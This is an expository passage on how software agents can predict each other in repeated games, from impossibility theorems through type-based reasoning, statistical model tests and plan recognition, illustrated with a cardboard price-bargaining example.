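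Agents that plan ahead are harder to analyse, because they might respond to each other in patterns that involve no randomising and are partly predictable. Foster and Young prove that these agents also fail to learn to predict each other. Suppose both forecast well over a long stretch. Neither can then expect to win much, because one side's gains are almost exactly the other's losses and each can roughly break even by choosing at random. But if either were almost certain to take a particular action, the other would foresee it and expect a sizeable win. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between actions, and this has probability zero.

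*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* concludes that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. More exactly, the squared gap between its forecasts and the other's true probabilities, averaged over all rounds so far, does not shrink to zero. Play does not come close to equilibrium either. Not every forecast need fail, since according to the published abstract the substantial errors occur "a positive fraction of the time".

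The theorem starts from a game between two players with finitely many actions, in which one player's gain must be exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium must give every action positive probability. Small, independent random amounts from a continuous distribution then change these payoffs once, before play starts, and each player sees only its own. Both players must see all moves, discount the future, maximise exactly, and base their forecasts only on the moves they have seen. Their priors, learning methods and degree of patience can be anything.

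Bargaining over the price of cardboard does not fit this description, because both sides lose if there is no deal, and the round-ten situation has equilibria in which one side concedes and the other holds firm. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game if the disturbances follow a normal distribution, but they show only a positive probability that someone never learns. That probability comes from the chance that the disturbances turn the game into something like matching pennies, and it may be tiny.

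An outsider may also find regularities that the players cannot use. Foster and Young point to fictitious play, in which each player assumes the other will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and responds accordingly. In matching pennies, the players' long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium frequencies. An auditor reading the delivery records could therefore correctly report that the seller underfills the front pallet about half the time, even if the buyer keeps choosing the wrong pallet to weigh.

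### Escaping the impossibility results

Foster and Young's result depends on players maximising exactly. *Belief Learning* reports that a variant of fictitious play in which players maximise only approximately converges to an approximate equilibrium in every game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent that maximises approximately is easier to forecast here because it randomises when its options are nearly equal. This is somewhat encouraging for predicting language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. However, Nachbar's theorem still applies, since it also covers players who randomise and maximise only approximately.

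Leike and colleagues found a more general solution by constructing a class of policies that contains every policy a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class itself. A player with such a prior has a grain of truth about any opponent in the class, including opponents that reason about that player in the same way.

The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which can lead to paradox. For example, if a program asks which of its two outputs is more likely and then produces the other one, any definite answer would be false. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the program's true probability is exactly p. Here it gives each answer with equal probability,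 so the program produces each output half the time and the oracle's answer is consistent. In the delivery game, the seller resembles this program, since it wants to do whatever the buyer's forecast rates as less likely.

The class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it is not diverse in his sense. His condition requires a deterministic counterpart for every policy that randomises, and the class lacks one for some policies that randomise through the oracle. Foster and Young's theorem also does not apply if a program can calculate each possible payoff. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a prior can give each a positive probability, whereas a continuous distribution gives every exact value zero probability.

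No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit computable. This means a program can produce a series of answers that converge on the right ones, though nobody can tell how close the current answer is. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor published an expanded treatment that connects the construction to Kalai and Lehrer's form of convergence. Both versions show that mutual prediction is logically possible for a very broad class of agents, but neither gives a practical way to achieve it.

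A grain of truth may also not be enough if the agents must learn how the world works as well as how the others behave. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that wrongly believes an action could do permanent damage may never try it, and so never discover the mistake. Their remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. The randomness makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. If all agents do this over the right class of hypotheses, they converge to an approximate equilibrium.

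In his 2022 reply, Thomas Norman required agents to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after moves that nobody makes, as Kang (2026) explains in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. This weaker requirement is enough to reconcile learning with best response in many games. For example, the cardboard buyer doesn't need to know how the seller would react to an opening offer of 20 euros if the buyer never has reason to make one.

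The impossibility remains for games in which, for every player, one amount is smaller than another. The first is the most the player can get by picking a single action when the other player knows that action and responds in its own best interest (if several responses are equally good, take the one that is worst for the first player). The second is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold the player when the player responds as well as it can. The delivery game is in this group, as is rock-paper-scissors. A buyer known to weigh the front pallet loses 10 euros every time, while one that chooses at random breaks even, and the same holds for a seller whose choice is known. The round-ten situation is outside the group because a seller that is certain to hold makes 10 euros, as the buyer's best response is to concede, while the lowest payoff to which the buyer can hold a well-responding seller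 is 5 euros.

Another suggestion is to give up complete hypotheses about the other agent. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent can use partial models. A buyer might then assume only that the seller never accepts less than 90 euros, which is much easier to get right than a model of the seller's complete policy.

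### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kang applied Norman's approach to language models. The older theorems assume that players always choose the best action given their beliefs, and Kang cites experiments in which language models did not. In one, the models' choices did not follow from the probabilities they had stated. Kang therefore assumes that an agent samples one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it, much as in Thompson sampling.

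An agent that acts on a single hypothesis drawn from its beliefs loses little once it is nearly sure. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss compared with using the full set of beliefs is at most 1 − Σ p², where the p's are the probabilities of the hypotheses. This bound is the chance that two independent draws would differ. If the buyer gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is at most 0.48, and it falls to at most about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

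Kang proves that if all agents behave in this way, their play eventually approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close to it. The proof also covers agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy experience, but not rock-paper-scissors or the other games that Norman's approach could not handle. Each agent also needs a finite list of possible opponent policies that includes the true one, and its observations must eventually rule out every policy on the list that would call for a different response. These conditions are a demanding form of the grain of truth, since the buyer would need the seller's actual policy on its list.

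To test the theory, Kang had Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game about marketing promotions, one about helping someone who may shirk, and one in which a seller chooses the quality of its goods while a buyer decides whether to buy. In the last game, the seller does best in any single round by supplying low quality, so a buyer that considers only that round does not buy. Good quality and steady trade can last only if both sides expect a deviation to have consequences later.

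Kang ran 20 games for each setting. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, after which every further round took place with probability 0.75. The model played in three ways. In the first, it chose its move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it. In the third, it predicted which policy from a menu the opponent was following, and software simulated possible replies and selected the best. The theory implies that predicting one move ahead should often be enough to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but that sustaining cooperation requires predicting whole policies. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed this.

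These tests provide very little evidence about how well agents can predict strangers, because each game paired two fresh copies of the same model with the same prompts and the same way of deciding. Kang also designed the menus so that observed moves would expose wrong guesses, and left out policies that would have looked the same as the cooperative one during play. The experiment therefore shows what agents can do when somebody has supplied the grain of truth. A buyer facing a wholesaler's agent of unknown make has no such menu, and even if it happened to have a correct one, 200 rounds would take it 20 Mondays.

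### How hard is the computation?

The theorems about learning mostly ignore computation time. A finite automaton is a simple kind of policy that shows why this matters. It has a fixed number of states and makes a set move in each one, and its next state depends on what the other side does. "Copy the buyer's last move" needs only two states, one for conceding and one for holding.

In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most a given number of states fits a given record of behaviour. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and none exists unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal. Accepting a somewhat larger automaton does not help in general, because Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1989 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton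 whose size is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest one that fits.

The buyer therefore cannot have a fast method that recovers the simplest rule behind every possible record. But NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst case, and does not make any particular seller hard to predict. If the seller's agent has at most five states and a known starting state, there are 2⁵ × 5¹⁰, or about 312 million, ways to fill in its moves and transitions, and an ordinary computer can try them all. With ten states, there are about 10²³, which is too many to try. Even then, a shortcut may work on the sellers that the buyer meets.

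The buyer also needs only good forecasts, which it might get without finding the smallest automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that forecasting well is hard too in the worst case, if certain problems used in cryptography are hard.

Gold's result also assumes that the learner must work with whatever record it is given. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify an automaton efficiently if it can run tests of its choice from the starting state and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. Bargaining gives the buyer part of this power, because the buyer chooses its own moves and each failed forecast from a deterministic model is a counterexample. But the buyer cannot reset a seller that remembers previous Mondays, and some tests are risky. To learn what the seller does after nine holds in a row, the buyer has to hold nine times and may go without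 cardboard that week.

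## How can behaviour be predicted from past actions?

The buyer's agent has a record of every price and move from past Mondays. It can use this record to build a model of the seller's policy from scratch, which Albrecht and Stone call policy reconstruction. Or it can take a few complete policies that the seller might be following and find which one fits the record best. Building from scratch assumes less about the seller but usually takes many more observations to produce good forecasts.

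### Counting moves

The simplest method is the counting rule from fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. If a seller conceded in two of three past rounds, the rule forecasts a 2/3 chance that it will concede in the next. This requires no knowledge of the game and fairly little data. Estimating a rate of about 0.7 to within ten percentage points takes roughly 80 rounds. But the rule assumes that the seller's moves do not depend on earlier events. Suppose the seller copies the buyer's last move nine times in ten, and the buyer concedes half the time. The buyer then ends up forecasting 0.5 in every round, for a Brier score of 0.25, when the best possible score against this seller is 0.09.

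The obvious fix is to keep separate counts for separate situations. A buyer that counts the seller's replies to concessions separately from its replies to holds will eventually forecast 0.9 and 0.1. Early forecasts can be too extreme, though. Suppose the buyer concedes, holds and concedes, and the seller copies each move one round later. After only these three observations, the counts give a probability of 1 that the seller concedes after a concession and 0 that it concedes after a hold. A common remedy is to start every count with some imaginary observations. If each situation starts with one imaginary concession and one imaginary hold, the forecasts become 3/4 and 1/3. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that instead starts from an equilibrium of the game and gradually shifts its forecasts towards the opponent's actual play.

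The number of counts grows exponentially with the length of history considered, so some methods choose the relevant history automatically. Jensen and colleagues' method keeps counts for every subset of the last few events and uses whichever subset gives the most certain forecast. This is risky early on, because a count of one out of one always looks certain. Chakraborty and Stone's method looks for the shortest stretch of recent history that predicts about as well as the longest. Neither method helps in a situation that has never come up before. Case-based reasoning handles new situations by predicting from the most similar past ones, but somebody has to define "similar". For example, a price of 96 euros is close to 95 by most measures, but a seller whose limit lies between them would treat the two differently.

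### Automata and neural networks

Some simple policies are awkward to capture by counting. Suppose the seller concedes after every third concession by the buyer, however far apart those are. A buyer that considers only the last five rounds will lose track when the three concessions span more than five rounds, while a finite automaton needs only a few states to keep track. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996), an agent infers such an automaton from the other agent's moves and its own. According to Albrecht and Stone, the learner checks after each move by the other agent whether its current automaton would have produced that move. If not, it revises the automaton, looking for the smallest one that fits the record.

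Finding the smallest automaton is hard in the worst case, but randomness is probably the more common obstacle. The method assumes the seller's choices are deterministic. If the seller's agent concedes once by accident, the learner has to add states to explain the accident, and these may make later forecasts less accurate. Probabilistic automata allow for accidents but require estimating more quantities.

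A neural network can represent a much wider range of policies. It takes a numerical description of the history and produces a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns higher probabilities to the moves in the record. The trained network can also predict moves after histories that were not in the training data, but these predictions are only reliable if the modelled agent resembles the agents in that data.

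*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) describes a game in which two players compete for food on a small grid with walls, and each sees only its surroundings. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses one player's recent observations to map where the opponent is probably heading. To train it, the researchers labelled each moment of finished games with the food that the opponent reached next. This required the opponent's true positions, which the player often could not see. They also had to train the predictor beforehand on simulated games between simple hand-written agents. Without this, its early maps were no better than noise, and the part of the system that chose moves learned to ignore them and rarely came to use them later.

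With these preparations, agents that used the predictor scored 95 to 99.9 per cent of what evenly matched players would each get on the map with scattered food, compared with 77 to 88 per cent for agents without it. These figures exclude failed training runs. The advantage carried over to a new kind of food-seeking opponent, but well-trained agents lost it against an opponent that just chased the player. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the predicted map after training, the agent kept its advantage where food was dense, so there the predictor had mainly made training more stable, and the agent hardly needed the predictions during play.

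The cardboard buyer collects about 500 rounds a year, far too few to train such a network from scratch. The buyer's maker could train one on simulated sellers or on other companies' records, but its predictions would then depend on the wholesaler's agent behaving like a seller in that data.

### Choosing among known types

A buyer that has to rely on experience with other sellers can do so explicitly by listing the policies it thinks possible. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) study this approach, called type-based reasoning, in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. They treat each policy, or type, as a black box, which can even be a program that learns. An expert can write the types by hand, or software can extract them from old records or generate them from a description of the game.

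Bayes' rule gives the probability of a type θ after a history H:

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

Here P(θ) is the prior, and the sum runs over all types on the list. The likelihood, L(H | θ), is the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to the moves the agent made.

Suppose the buyer considers three types of seller equally likely. A conciliatory seller concedes with probability 0.8 in every round, and a tough one with probability 0.2. A mirror copies the buyer's last move with probability 0.9. The buyer concedes, holds and concedes, and the seller's moves one round later are concede, hold and concede. (The seller's move in round one is left out, since a mirror has nothing to copy yet.)

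| Type | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 1/3 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.14 |
| Tough | 1/3 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.04 |
| Mirror | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.82 |

To forecast the other agent's next move, the buyer averages the types' predictions, weighted by these posteriors. If the buyer has just conceded, the chance that the other agent concedes is 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If the buyer has just held, the last term becomes 0.82 × 0.1 and the chance falls to about 0.20. A frequency count over the same three observations gives 2/3 in both cases. The type-based forecast is sharper because the buyer had included a mirroring type before bargaining began, and its accuracy depends on how well that type describes the other agent.

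### From beliefs to moves

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is an algorithm for choosing actions on the basis of such beliefs. It takes its name from John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory, and Richard Bellman, whose equation relates the value of an action now to the value of the best actions later. For one other agent and an environment without chance events, the value of action a after history H is

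E(a | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_b π(b | H, θ) [u(a, b) + γ max_a′ E(a′ | H, a, b)]

where b is the other agent's action and π(b | H, θ) is its probability under type θ. The immediate payoff is u(a, b), and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later payoffs. The last term is the value of the best next action once a and b have become part of the history. HBA chooses the action with the highest value. Because it recalculates the beliefs at every imagined future step, it allows for how the other agent would react and for what the buyer would learn.

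Suppose the buyer reaches round nine with the beliefs in the table. It has just conceded, and the prices stand at 90 and 100 euros. The buyer would pay up to 105, so a deal at 95 is worth 10 to it.

- If the buyer concedes, there is a 0.86 chance that the seller does too and they agree on 95. If the seller holds, the buyer's best plan for round ten is worth 7.35 on average. The total is 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 7.35, or about 9.63.
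- If the buyer holds, the seller will still probably concede in round nine, but a mirror would copy the hold in round ten. The buyer would then do best to concede itself, which is worth 10.49 on average. If both hold in round nine, a deal is unlikely and the last round is worth only 2.65. The total is about 9.39.

HBA therefore concedes. A buyer that used the same record but forecast 2/3 regardless of its own move would value conceding at 8.89 and holding at 10.00, so it would hold.

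The calculation grows quickly as the buyer looks further ahead. One Monday has at most 4¹⁰ courses of play (about a million), which a computer can check in full. Four Mondays have up to about 10²⁴, which is too many to check, so in practice programs look only a few steps ahead or sample possible futures at random.

An extension of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that HBA's forecasts eventually become correct if the prior contains a grain of truth and the other agent keeps to its type. But Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that the choice of prior can have a lasting effect on payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead HBA plans. One possible reason the effect lasts is that a wrong prior can keep the buyer from making the moves that would correct it.

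### When the true type is missing

Now suppose the wholesaler's agent follows a policy other than the three types in the table, which are still the only ones the buyer considers. The agent concedes in ten rounds over the first two Mondays to make the buyer expect concessions, then holds in every round on the third Monday and waits for the buyer to give in. The buyer concedes in every other round throughout.

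After the ten concessions, the posterior probability of "conciliatory" is above 0.9999. Yet that policy is wrong, and it gives the first hold on the third Monday a probability of only 0.2. The buyer then revises its belief slowly, because each hold multiplies the odds of "tough" against "conciliatory" by four, and each of the ten concessions had divided them by four. The two types become equally likely only after ten holds, when the week's bargaining is over. By then the predicted probability of a concession in the next round has fallen only to about 0.5.

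The posteriors don't show whether any type on the list is accurate, because they always add up to 1 over the listed types. They measure how well each type fits compared with the others, so a bad type can have a posterior close to 1 if the alternatives are worse. Albrecht and Stone point out that such a type may be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it gave the observed moves a nonzero probability.

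In a simulated chase game, Barrett and colleagues (2011) found that a type-based agent could perform well without knowing its partners' true types if it knew sufficiently similar ones. A similar type would not have helped the cardboard buyer, however, because the seller behaved much like a conciliatory one for two Mondays and differed only once the buyer had come to rely on it.

### Testing a model on its own

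Instead of asking which type fits best, the buyer can ask whether a particular model fits at all. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, present a statistical test for this, which needs no rival hypothesis. It works as follows:

1. After each round, the test adds the seller's actual move to one sequence. It draws a move at random from the probabilities in the hypothesis and adds it to a second, artificial sequence.
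2. One or more score functions measure how well each sequence fits the hypothesis, and the test averages the differences between the scores over all rounds so far.
3. The test generates further artificial sequences, for example 50, and compares them with the first artificial one in the same way. This shows how large a difference chance produces when the hypothesis is true. A skewed version of the bell curve summarises the results.
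4. If the real difference lies far enough out on this curve, the test rejects the hypothesis.

One of the score functions divides the probability of the actual move under a hypothesis by that of the most likely move. Under the "conciliatory" hypothesis, the seller concedes with probability 0.8 and holds with probability 0.2, so a concession scores 1 and a hold scores 0.25. A seller who fits this hypothesis averages 0.85, while a tough one averages 0.4.

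Albrecht and Ramamoorthy count a difference as "far enough" to reject the hypothesis if the curve's height there is less than 0.01 times its height at the peak. They treat this ratio as an approximate p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the hypothesis is true. For an ordinary bell curve, the ratio reaches 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, where the usual two-sided p-value is only about 0.002, so rejection takes stronger evidence than the 0.01 threshold suggests.

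They first tried the test on agents that followed long sequences of random probabilities and ignored each other. In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, the test was often right at nearly 100 per cent of the time steps, even when agents had 20 actions. A score based only on overall action frequencies was very bad at detecting wrong hypotheses, because all these agents used every action about equally often in the long run. With 20 actions and 100 artificial sequences, each step took less than 10 milliseconds.

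The test did less well with agents that react to each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 simple games and three kinds of adaptive agent, including decision trees and neural networks. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. It relies on passive observation, so it yields no evidence against a hypothesis that is wrong only about situations that never arise. Accuracy improved considerably when the modelling agent made random moves, especially against decision trees, but stayed fairly low against neural networks. Some of the networks were formally different but behaved almost identically, so failing to tell those apart may do little harm.

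No test of this kind could have warned the cardboard buyer in advance, because ten concessions in a row are not suspicious: a truly conciliatory seller produces them with probability 0.11. On the third Monday, a test that counts holds over the whole record would reject "conciliatory" at the 1 per cent level only after the ninth hold, because the ten earlier concessions still count as evidence for that label. A test of only the last three rounds would reject it after three holds in a row, which have a probability of 0.008 if the seller is conciliatory. But at ten rounds a week, that test would give a false alarm about three times a year. Waiting for five holds in a row would reduce this to about once in seven or eight years.

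After rejecting a model, the buyer still needs a replacement. It can build a new model or use a cautious default, such as the move with the best worst-case outcome.

### Agents that change

The seller on the third Monday still had a fixed policy, and a type covering all three weeks could have described it. If the wholesaler replaces its agent, or the agent learns, the buyer has another problem, because old observations may describe a policy the seller no longer follows. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this "policy drift" and lists it among the main difficulties in inferring a policy from past moves.

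The simplest way to handle a seller whose behaviour changes is to give older rounds less weight. If the buyer gives each round 0.8 times the weight of the one after it, its forecasts depend mostly on about the last five rounds. When the seller concedes ten times and then holds five times, a plain count puts the probability of a concession at 0.67, while the discounted count puts it at 0.30. However, discounting makes forecasts noisier when the seller's behaviour is steady. If the seller concedes at random seven times in ten, the discounted forecasts keep fluctuating around the true rate, and their expected Brier score is 0.233, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 0.7. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, so the noise removes more than half of the advantage over that baseline.

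Type-based reasoning has a similar trade-off. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that switches at random between a type that always takes one action and a type that always takes another. Once the agent has used both actions, each type has given zero probability to an observed action, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and fails. Adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them lets the beliefs settle on the correct half and half. But adding gives the wrong beliefs for some agents that never switch. Suppose the seller always concedes, and the buyer considers two possible types for the seller, "always concedes" and "tosses a coin". Each round adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's, so the beliefs settle at 2/3 and 1/3, however long the buyer watches. Multiplying would have made the buyer practically certain of the right answer.

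If changes are rare but large, detecting them and starting afresh works better than forgetting at a constant rate. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proposes an algorithm that restarts a basic learner in response to possible changes, without knowing in advance how often the opponent will switch policies. It adapts both to the number of switches and to a measure of how much the opponent's policies vary. It needs both because the second measure can be as high for an opponent that switches only once as for one that is far harder to deal with. The guarantee covers the learner's payoff relative to a benchmark, not its ability to forecast the opponent's next move.

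An agent's behaviour can appear to change when the agent is following a fixed rule whose inputs vary. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) simulates a radar that chooses its frequencies while a jammer tries to block them. In one test, the jammer chose its frequencies from those in the radar's last two pulses, so its behaviour changed from round to round even though its rule stayed the same. The radar's learning method did about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and sometimes better. A seller that copies the buyer's last move is a simpler case. A buyer that forgets old rounds will keep revising its predictions as the seller's moves change, which it wouldn't need to do if it based each prediction on its own last move.

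### Agents that learn about each other

When both agents learn, each one's changes can make the other's knowledge out of date. Vidal and Durfee (2018), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, provide equations for how this plays out on average. They define an agent's error, e, as the probability that it takes an action other than the best one, given what the others currently do. Four further quantities determine the error in the next round:

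- The change rate, c, is the probability that the agent changes a wrong choice to something else.
- The learning rate, l, is the probability that it changes a wrong choice to the right one.
- The retention rate, r, is the probability that it keeps a right choice.
- Volatility, v, is the probability that the best action itself changes from one round to the next.

The framework's name, CLRI, stands for change rate, learning rate, retention rate and the impact of one agent on another. With n possible actions, the expected error in the next round is

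e′ = 1 − r + v(nr − 1)/(n − 1) + e[r − l + v(n(l − r) + l − c)/(n − 1)]

This formula assumes that new choices and new best actions are spread evenly over the alternatives, and that agents are right or wrong independently of one another. In an example with 20 actions, r = c = 1, l = 0.3 and v = 0.2, the error starts at 0.95 and settles at 0.44.

With only two actions, such as concede and hold, an agent that changes a wrong choice always switches to the right one, so c equals l. If the agent also never abandons a right choice, the formula simplifies to e′ = v + e(1 − l)(1 − 2v). With l = 0.3, the error falls by 30 per cent a round towards zero if the best action never changes (v = 0). The error settles at about 0.14 if the best action changes in one round out of twenty, at about 0.34 if it changes in one round out of five, and at 0.5, the same as choosing at random, if it changes half the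 time.

In these equations, volatility comes entirely from the other agents' learning. For the buyer, it is the probability that the seller changes its choice, multiplied by the impact, the probability that such a change alters the buyer's best action. As the seller makes fewer errors, it changes its choice less often, which makes the buyer's problem easier too. Vidal and Durfee calculate that two agents with little impact on each other can both reach errors near zero. As the impact grows, their errors fairly abruptly become much larger and persist.

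A game in which both agents want to choose the same action is a separate case, because the two are always right or wrong together. If they start with different actions and each always switches to the other's last choice, they keep swapping forever, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor. If one stops learning and keeps the same action, the other matches it at once.

Vidal and Durfee compared their equations with a simulated market in which two learning sellers chose among 20 prices and a buyer took the cheapest offer. The predicted errors rose and fell much like the real ones, but the real ones started falling later because the sellers explored at random early on. They also compared their equations with published results for 100 agents learning a convention, and the predicted final errors were within 0.05 of the observed ones. They chose some of the learning rates by trying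 values until the curves fitted, which weakens this evidence.

The framework would be hard to apply to the wholesaler's agent. The buyer does not know the agent's learning rates, and the equations assume that the situation in each round is independent of earlier moves, which is false when prices carry over. Vidal and Durfee also note that the equations cannot predict which actions the agents will favour. The equations are more useful to a market designer who wants to know whether the agents' learning is likely to settle down.

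### The cost of probing

A buyer that always acts cautiously learns little about how the seller would react to other behaviour. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that builds models of its opponents. But the other agent may respond to an exploratory move in ways that cannot be undone.

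Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two possible types of opponent. Both types cooperate after the first player cooperates. After a defection, each may switch to defecting forever, the first type with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. The first player can tell the types apart only by defecting, which risks permanent retaliation. If the opponent retaliates, it is five times as likely to be the second type as the first, assuming both were equally likely beforehand. From then on, both types behave identically, so the first player can learn nothing more about which type it faces.

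Whether a probe is worthwhile can depend on how long the retaliation lasts, which the buyer doesn't know in advance. Suppose the usual deal is worth 5 euros a week to the buyer, and firmly refusing to concede might get it a deal worth 10 euros a week from then on. The buyer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the seller will retaliate by not trading. Over 50 weeks, never probing is worth 250 euros. If the retaliation lasts one week and the usual deals then resume, probing is worth 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 245, or 296 euros. If the retaliation is permanent, probing is worth only 100 euros.

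HBA makes this comparison automatically because the possible futures it evaluates include both what the buyer would learn from a move and how each type would react. However, it can account for retaliation only if some type on its list retaliates and it plans far enough ahead to include the resulting harm. Choosing an occasional move at random takes much less computation but ignores this risk. Albrecht and Stone consider safe and efficient exploration an open problem.

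An agent's designer can deliberately make its behaviour hard to learn by probing. *Learn your opponent's strategy (in polynomial time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes an automaton for the prisoner's dilemma that rewards the other player for following a particular cycle of moves. Any deviation leads into a chain of punishing states, which the player can escape only by making a secret, randomly chosen sequence of moves. With 20 states, half of them in the cycle, a player that guesses has one chance in 1,024 of completing the cycle without a mistake. The expected time to learn the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

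Mor and colleagues also identify a class of simpler automata that the other player can learn in polynomial time. Each has one cycle and one punishment chain, with states of the same kind grouped together, so there are fewer than 24Q³ such automata with Q states. A maker that wants to use punishment to keep its trading partners cooperating has good reason to choose from this class, since a partner must work out how to end the punishment before it can cooperate again.

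## Does inferring goals and beliefs improve prediction?

The manufacturer wins a large order, so its agent has to ask for ten pallets of cardboard instead of one. The record contains no sale of ten pallets, so the buyer can't use counts of past moves to forecast how the seller's agent will respond. But if the buyer knows that the wholesaler wants to empty its warehouse by the end of the month, it can predict a discount. A goal ranks outcomes, including those of actions nobody has taken yet. To turn the goal into a forecast, the buyer also needs to know what each action would achieve, and must assume that the seller's agent chooses sensibly, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

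Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, considers such rare situations a main reason to give machines a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Cuzzolin leaves open how this ability can make up for missing observations if a machine must also learn the ability from observations. Even in familiar situations, an agent's goal may not determine its next action because, as Albrecht and Stone point out, a plan often fixes only part of the order of its steps. After a hundred ordinary Mondays, counts of past behaviour may well predict the next concession better than inferred goals do.

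### Recognising goals by planning

Plan recognition means working out an agent's goal, and the steps it intends to take, from its actions so far. Many methods compare these actions with a plan library, which lists ways of reaching each goal. Libraries are tedious to write and may omit the plan that the agent is following. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, do without one. Their method needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and a description of the available actions with their effects and costs. For each goal, it works as follows:

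1. A planning program finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in the right order.
2. The program finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without including that sequence.
3. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the difference D.
4. The likelihood of the observed actions, if the agent has this goal, is 1/(1 + exp(bD)). The constant b sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans.

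Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

Suppose the seller's agent offers a lower price per pallet if the buyer takes two. The buyer thinks the seller is either clearing old stock or finding out how much the buyer will pay, and considers these equally likely. Each message costs 1, and b = 1. A seller clearing stock needs three messages to reach its goal with this offer and five without it. A seller testing the buyer needs four with the offer and three without it.

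| Possible goal | Cost with the offer | Cost without it | D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old stock | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Test the buyer | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Ramírez and Geffner show that an observer should ask how easily the agent could have reached a goal without the observed actions, as well as whether those actions make the goal harder to reach. Suppose an agent on a grid moves one square up, and its destination may be straight ahead, ahead to the left or ahead to the right. The move lies on a shortest route to all three. But an agent heading straight ahead would have needed a detour to avoid the move, while an agent heading for either of the other destinations could have started sideways without lengthening its route. On an open grid, D is −2 for the destination straight ahead and 0 for the others. With b = 1 and equal priors, their probabilities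 are 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27.

The method also tolerates inefficient agents. In another example, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations, and its path doesn't match a shortest route to any of them. An earlier version, which assumed perfect efficiency, would have ruled out all six. The new version still ranks them, but it puts the true destination first only late in the walk.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated domains, including spelling words with blocks, attacking computer servers and preparing meals. Given half of the agent's actions, the method with an exact planner always ranked the true goal first or tied for first. Given a tenth, it did so in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the domain, but in the blocks domain an average of six out of twenty goals tied for first. The exact planner also took 20 to 35 minutes per blocks problem. A fast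 planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but given half the actions, it ranked the true goal first in only 54 per cent of cases.

These agents were following plans that the researchers had generated for goals on the list. The method also assumes that the effect of every action is certain and that the observer knows the starting situation. The cardboard buyer doesn't know the wholesaler's stock or all the goals it might have, and the effect of the wholesaler's offer depends on the buyer's reply.

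### Agents that know someone is watching

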